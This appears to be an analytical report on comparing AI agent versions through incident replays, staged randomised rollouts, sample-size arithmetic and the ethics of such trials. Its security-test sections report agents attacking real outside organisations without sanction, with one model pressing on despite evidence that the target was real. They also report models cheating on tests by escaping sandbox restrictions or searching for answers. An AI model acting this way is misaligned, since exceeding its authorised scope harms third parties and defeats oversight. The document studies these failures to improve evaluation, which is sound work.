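A fault in the harness can end a run and make an agent seem responsible. Wang and colleagues mostly studied runs from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs in which people had read each run and named the agent responsible. In 58 of these, an agent called the orchestrator directed several others. The researchers searched the raw text and found that in 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

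The labels attributed 4 of the 25 to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web browser. Labels could only name agents, so none named the harness. A developer who used them to decide what to fix would have spent her time working on the web browser agent.

Some of the labels may still be partly right, since an agent could have been going wrong before the crash. Replaying the runs without the filter would show how many would have succeeded. Replaying them with another company's model could give the wrong answer, because the filter would change along with the model. If the crashes stopped, the original model would seem to have caused them.

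### Replays of incidents in security tests

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to a technical report quoted by Willison (2026). The institute knows of no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off.

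eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts don't give a failure rate for either model without the number of runs each one had. The actions also came in groups, since ten runs produced all 19. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack.

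In separate incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during Anthropic's own security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these with the British case, in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error left the connection open although the instructions said there was no internet access. To investigate, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw.

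Adding clues about the real situation distinguished a model that had mistaken its permissions from one that carried on despite the warnings. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Stronger hints that they were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

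A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, stopped its attack in the original run after identifying the target as real. In most reruns from around that point, it continued the attack. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated how careful the model was.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower figure to real systems.

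### Similar cheating rates, different methods

Running two models on the same tasks can also show whether they fail in the same way. AISI measured how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, running each model 475 times. It defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates.

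| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

If the runs are independent, a gap as large as the one between Sol and GPT-5.5 would arise by chance more than half the time. A gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the six possible comparisons among four models. So although Sol had gone beyond its instructions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's tests, it did not clearly cheat more here.

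The methods differed more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their sandbox. The institute thinks that training methods, not just ability, strongly influence cheating. Because their methods differ, two models that cheat equally often could pose quite different risks to a user, depending on whether her machine has a weak sandbox or an open internet connection.

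### What a replay can miss

The developer may be unable to restore the original conditions, because a deletion can destroy the files and logs she needs, web pages change, and a company may have updated its harness since. Some failures can still be recreated. For example, a disposable account with a dummy home folder would be enough to test whether GPT-5.5 deletes the home folder, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But if the cause was something nobody noticed, such as an odd link in one folder, a rebuilt machine won't contain it, and every model will pass.

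Companies also withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can run the comparison. An analyst who expects to need it should rerun her tasks on the old model while it is still available and save the results. She should also save the settings, because the same model can behave differently if its default reasoning effort changes.

A shortened replay may remove the circumstances that led to the failure. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from that work without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system, so a test built from a few isolated steps would have made the model look safer.

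The choice of tasks can favour one model. Suppose two models each fail reliably on 10 of 1,000 tasks, but on different ones. If the developer replays only the ten tasks the new model failed, the new model will fail all ten and the old model none, although they are equally reliable. For this reason, Huang and colleagues left out every task they had built to reproduce a particular agent's mistake from their matched replay. A fair set would include tasks the old model failed, as well as ordinary work chosen before anyone knew the outcome.

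An ordinary set has the opposite weakness, since it may contain nothing like the disk migration or ambitious clean-up that caused the trouble. The choice of what to score also matters. After its first round of training, the customer-service model that Jiang and colleagues describe completed many more simulated cases than the untrained version, but it also had more confirmed failures than either that version or GPT-5.4. After five more rounds, inspectors found that its bad-case rate was 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, yet GPT-5.4 still completed slightly more of the simulated cases. A company mainly concerned with avoiding failures would have preferred the wrong model at both stages if it had looked only at completed cases.

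Finally, a rare failure may not recur in the reruns. If the new model deletes the folder in 1 of 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 100 reruns will show no deletion. Even then, by the rule of three, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. In the earlier full-access example, the old model failed in 2 of every 1,000 clean-up sessions and the new one in 12. To have a good chance of detecting this sixfold difference, the developer would need more than 1,000 runs of each model. The developer could afford that for short tasks, since the runs in *Agent Meltdowns* cost about $0.18 to $2.38 each on average, depending on the model. For a ten-hour task, the runs would take more than 20,000 hours of agent work.

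## Randomised and staged rollouts

A replay includes only the hazards that the analyst knows to copy. A company about to release a model can also randomly assign people to the new model or the old one and compare how the two perform on those people's own machines and jobs.

### When everyone switches on one day

Suppose a company replaces the old model for all its users on a Monday, and failures triple that week. The model version changed on Monday, but launch traffic and an updated harness may have arrived on the same date. Every user was also in the first week after a switch. For any machine,

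$$\text{time since the switch} = \text{today's date} - \text{date of the switch}$$

If all machines switch on the same date, they have the same time since the switch on any given day, so comparing them can't separate the three effects. Comparing one week with the next can't either, because all three change together.

Switching users to the new model on staggered dates solves much of this problem. Suppose the company divides its users into four groups at random. The old model fails in 2 of every 10,000 sessions. For every 10,000 sessions, strained servers add 3 failures in week 3, the new model permanently adds 1, and the first week after switching adds another 4.

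| Failures per 10,000 sessions | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in week 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Switches in week 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Switches in week 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Keeps the old model | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

If everyone had switched in week 3, failures would have jumped from 2 to 10 and then fallen to 3, and the company couldn't have told how much each cause contributed to the jump. With a staged rollout, it can measure the servers' effect in the group that keeps the old model. In week 4, machines in their first week with the new model have 7 failures, machines past their first week have 3, and machines with the old model have 2.

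The groups have to be chosen at random. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 by giving it to a small group of partners two weeks before everyone else, but those partners may have differed from later customers in their work and their precautions.

Medical researchers call a trial with random, staggered switching dates a stepped wedge. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) distinguishes calendar time from exposure time, which is the time since a group began the treatment. The effect may change with exposure time, for example if doctors on a hospital ward get better at giving a new treatment with practice. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) warns that assuming a constant effect can bias estimates. In the table, the new model's six group-weeks average 3 more failures than the old model's in the same weeks. This average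 understates the difference in the first week and overstates it in every later week.

In a standard stepped wedge, every group eventually switches to the new treatment, so no group is left on the old one for comparison in the last period. Websites avoid this by keeping a holdout group. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, explains that platforms such as Facebook keep some users out of all their experiments to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

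The best design depends on what the company wants to know. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison by Lee and Cheung, in which the stepped wedge gave the most precise estimate of the effect just after a switch. Long-term effects were usually easier to measure by observing everyone before switching one group and leaving the other alone. A company worried about the first days after a switch should therefore stagger its rollout, while one worried that the new model is permanently worse should keep a large group on the old model.

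### Old and new models on old and new machines

A staggered rollout can show that the first week is worse, but not why. Users might have had just as bad a first week with the old model on a machine where no agent had worked before.

To test this, the company can randomly assign the old or new model to machines that have never run an agent ("new machines" in the table), and do the same for machines where the old model has run for months. The table gives illustrative failures per 10,000 sessions, counting only each machine's first ten sessions after assignment.

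| Explanation | Old model, used machine | New model, used machine | Old model, new machine | New model, new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is worse | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| New machines are riskier | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both, with effects that multiply | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Each model sets off different hazards | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, users have cleared only the old model's hazards, as in the earlier example. Failures triple on used machines, where most upgrades happen, in three of the four rows. A trial limited to existing customers therefore could not distinguish between those three explanations.

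In ordinary use, the company can randomise which model people get, but not whether their computers have run an agent before. People whose computers have never run an agent are mostly new to agents, and may be more cautious or have simpler work than experienced users. Experienced users who buy a new computer offer a better comparison. In a laboratory, the company could randomly assign testers either a clean virtual machine or a copy on which the old model has already completed 20 sessions.

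### Hiding the model version from users

People who know they have a new model may give it jobs they have been saving, watch it more closely, and blame it sooner when a file goes missing. The company should therefore run the old and new models in the same harness, display the same name for both, and not tell users which one they have. The people who decide whether a session contained a failure shouldn't know either.

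In METR's experiment, developers knew whether they could use AI for each task. Some left tasks off their lists, and some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. Users of an agent could similarly abandon a job when they get the old model and try again later, hoping to get the new one. To keep this from distorting the results, the harness can assign the model after the user submits a request, and the analyst can count every request under its assigned model, including abandoned ones.

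Users who don't know which model they have can still adapt to how it behaves. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly assigned 1,893 people to the image generator DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Participants had to reproduce a picture as closely as they could, using at least ten prompts. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer, but running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

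People using an agent could discover within a few sessions that their new model is more capable and start giving it larger and riskier jobs. The trial would then measure the combined effect of the model and the change in work, which may be what a company needs to know when deciding whether to release the model. To measure the model alone, an analyst could use only each person's first request after assignment, although this leaves far fewer sessions.

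Hiding the version also removes the effect of users' launch-day behaviour from the trial. To study that effect, the company could truthfully tell two groups that they may have a new model, give it to only one of them, and leave a third group on the old model with no announcement. Comparing the two groups on the old model would show how many failures come from the announcement.

### The number of sessions needed

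For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of sessions needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 1 to 3 failures per 10,000 sessions, *n* is about 78,000. The company would expect about 8 failures with the old model and 23 with the new one.

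| Rise in failures per 10,000 sessions | Sessions in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 235,000 |
| 1 to 3 | 78,000 |
| 1 to 10 | 11,000 |
| 20 to 60 | 3,900 |

A developer who runs ten sessions every working day would need about 30 years to complete 78,000 sessions. That total is enough only if the sessions are independent. If the company assigns models by user, each user has 50 sessions, and the correlation within users is 0.1, the earlier design effect of 5.9 raises the requirement to about 460,000 sessions in each group.

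Assigning a model separately for each session avoids most of this drawback, because each user contributes to both groups. But if one model sets off a hazard and the user removes it, the other model benefits too. And if the models alternate on a machine, researchers can't measure either model's first week there. Assignment by session therefore suits a comparison of the models, but testing the first-days hypothesis requires assigning each machine to a single model.

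A smaller organisation can count near misses, such as when an automatic check blocks a command to delete files outside the task folder. If near misses are 20 times as common as actual losses and also triple with the new model, 3,900 sessions per group are enough. The same check must be applied to both models. Counting only the commands that users refuse would miss most near misses, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Near misses may also rise without a matching rise in losses, for example if the new model proposes more deletions but usually stops to verify the path.

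Several organisations can pool their data if they agree on what counts as a failure. Each should assign models at random among its own users. The analyst should compare the models within each organisation before combining the results, for the same reason as when comparing them within each user.

An organisation can also run both models in parallel on copies of each day's tasks and keep one result for each task. This avoids the bias of replaying only known failures, but it roughly doubles the computing bill and doesn't work for tasks that change a live system, such as sending email. It also doesn't greatly reduce the number of tasks needed if failures are rare and thinly spread, so it works best when the organisation counts near misses as well.

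### Novelty effects in online experiments

Website operators have long had trouble with short experiments. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes the novelty effect, in which users respond more strongly to a feature because it is unfamiliar, so early results overstate the lasting effect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports finding many novelty effects, most of them unknown to the experimenters, by looking for a steady trend in the daily difference between groups. Large changes were among the most prone to these effects because users explore new features in the first few days, as they might with a new model. But an experiment that starts on a weekend can produce a very similar trend.

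A trend can also come from changes in the outside world. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google, when studying whether people learn to ignore search advertisements, separated that learning from outside changes. One group saw a changed version of the search page for months. Each day, Google also showed that version to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one. Both groups saw the same page on the same day, so any difference between them came from their earlier experience.

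For agents, this resembles the earlier same-day comparison of machines in their first and tenth weeks with a model, except that the company would choose at random which machines receive the model today. Each day, the new group needs machines that have not yet used the model, so measuring an effect that lasts a full week would require groups that start on different dates and stay on the new model.

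Google also used a "post-period", when it gave both groups the same version after the experiment. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they had experienced before. An AI company could similarly move both groups to the old model. If failures are then more common among people who had been using the new model, it may have left them with riskier habits or wider permissions.

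Using these methods, Google found that people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, so it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short experiment can miss this effect and suggest that more advertisements bring in more money.

### Checking results continuously

A company that suspects a fault will want to look at the results before it has collected 78,000 sessions. Software companies often use a canary test, which gives a new release to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the current version. Engineers stop the release if it performs worse.

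Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix kept repeating tests designed to be run once. They simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 of the comparisons and another in 57, while a sequential test raised none. In real releases, the sequential test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing and 65 seconds to detect a delay in starting them. Netflix's older approach would have taken 30 minutes or more.

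One way to allow unlimited checks is to divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among them. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the analyst can give check number *k* an allowance of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the total never exceeds 5%. Netflix uses a more efficient method with the same guarantee.

File deletions by agents are much rarer than plays on Netflix, so an analyst can check after each failure. Suppose the new and old models always have the same number of sessions. If they are equally reliable, half the failures should come from the new model, and if its failure rate is three times as high, three-quarters should. Each failure with the new model therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate by 1.5, and each failure with the old one halves it. If the models are equally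 reliable, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst looks. She can stop the rollout when it does, for example at eight failures with the new model and none with the old, ten and one, or eleven and two.

Detecting a rise in the rate from 1 to 3 per 10,000 takes roughly 60,000 sessions in each group on average, while detecting a rise to 10 takes only about 10,000. Both groups run at the same time, so a busy afternoon affects both. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test for counts of errors that allows their overall rate to change over time.

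If the models are equally reliable, a test like this may never end, so Lindon and colleagues added a rule that stops it once any remaining difference is very likely too small to matter.

Stopping a rollout early can also lead a company to mistake first-days problems for faults in the new model. If the control group keeps the old model on machines where it has worked for months, an alarm on the third day may be due only to the risks of switching. The alarm would justify pausing the rollout, but the company would still need to compare both models on new machines before concluding that the new one is worse.

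### Published comparisons of agents in real use

In September 2025, Google ran one of the largest published trials, comparing Gemini with a version trained further on its internal code (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026, *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*). The company randomly assigned 29,000 of its developers to one of the two models without telling them which, and the analysis covered seven full working days. Most of the use was in programming agents. Developers with the specialised model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and 17% more of the code they accepted survived into their final submissions.

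Some developers given ordinary Gemini noticed that it was worse and looked for ways around the experiment to "restore access" to the specialised model, which suggests that they had used that model before. If so, the control group was adjusting to a change of model while many in the other group were not, which could explain part of the difference.

Kini and colleagues measured productivity, but a trial of this size could also have measured destructive failures. If each developer ran five sessions a day and half the developers had each model, each group would have had about 500,000 sessions. If sessions by the same user had a correlation of 0.1, those would be equivalent to about 115,000 independent sessions, enough to detect a rise from 1 to 3 failures per 10,000 sessions.

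OpenHands, which makes an open-source programming agent, assigned models separately for each conversation. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, describe several experiments, each lasting two to three weeks, with more than 36,000 sessions in total. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating. With 150 ratings per model, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.9% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 95% interval ran from −4.0% to 11.8%. To narrow the interval, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the missing ratings and used the real ones to correct its errors. This changed the estimate to 5.0% and the interval to 2.0% to 8.1%.

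In another of these experiments, users rated GPT-5 about 7% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 had done better on six of seven related benchmarks. A fixed set of tasks can therefore rank models differently from real use. Yet the judge found fewer failures in the GPT-5 sessions. For example, it found that the agent left work incomplete in 35% of rated sessions with GPT-5 and 46% with Claude. This is probably because the judge looked for failures in what users wrote, and GPT-5 users wrote about 30% fewer messages. Users who gave up early left less evidence of what had gone wrong.

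The programming tool Cursor tests new versions of its own model, Composer, with people who use its "Auto" setting. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.3% more of one improved version's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. They give few details of the test's design. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so a user who notices a change from one day to the next may be comparing several versions.

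During this training, Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. In a trial that counted only destructive failures, such a model would look safer simply because it did less, so a company should also count completed tasks.

None of these trials reports how often each version deleted files or did other serious damage, and none varies the model version and the machine's history independently.

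### Objections to randomised trials

The most serious objection is that a company should not knowingly give people a model that may delete their files. The strength of this objection depends on what the company would do without a trial. When the evidence against a model is weak, the alternative may be a full release, which exposes far more people than a small trial. If the new model causes 2 extra failures per 10,000 sessions, a trial of 78,000 sessions will cause about 16 extra failures, while a full release of 20 million sessions will cause 4,000.

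A trial is harder to defend when the evidence is strong. Once OpenAI had found the same home-folder error in several reports, it did not need to expose more users to confirm that the error existed. It could fix the error and test the fix on disposable machines.

A company can reduce the harm to users in a trial by saving a copy of each user's files before every session. If the model deletes a file, the deletion still counts as a failure, but the user can recover the file. Backups can't undo a sent email or restore a database on another company's server, so the trial should exclude sessions where the model has access to email or other companies' servers. The trial's results won't apply to those sessions.

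Consent is another difficulty. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users rarely know they are part of an experiment, and suggests telling them afterwards when advance notice would distort the results. Telling people afterwards may be acceptable when comparing two health messages, but they should know in advance about a risk to their files. The company can ask users to agree to receive either of two versions without telling them which one they will get. People who agree may be less cautious than those who refuse, so the measured failure rates may not apply to everyone.

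*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* describes a similar debate in medicine, where some researchers want to compare minor variations in usual care without ethical approval because they regard such comparisons as quality improvement. A company could make the same argument for comparing two models it considers ready for release, but not for testing a model it suspects of destroying data.

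People may also object to a trial even if they would accept either model. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) defend the finding that people rate an experiment less favourably than the treatments it compares. Mazar and colleagues had argued that this aversion was neither robust nor general, but Bas and colleagues point out that it appeared in Mazar and colleagues' direct replication. A company might therefore attract more criticism for a small random trial than for switching everyone to the new model at once.

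A randomised rollout also requires the company to keep the old model running, and customers who pay for a particular version may not accept another. Colleagues who share a code repository can affect each other's results. If the new model damages a shared file, a colleague's session with the old model may fail. The company can avoid this by assigning each team to a single model, but sessions within a team are likely to be alike, so the trial then needs more sessions.
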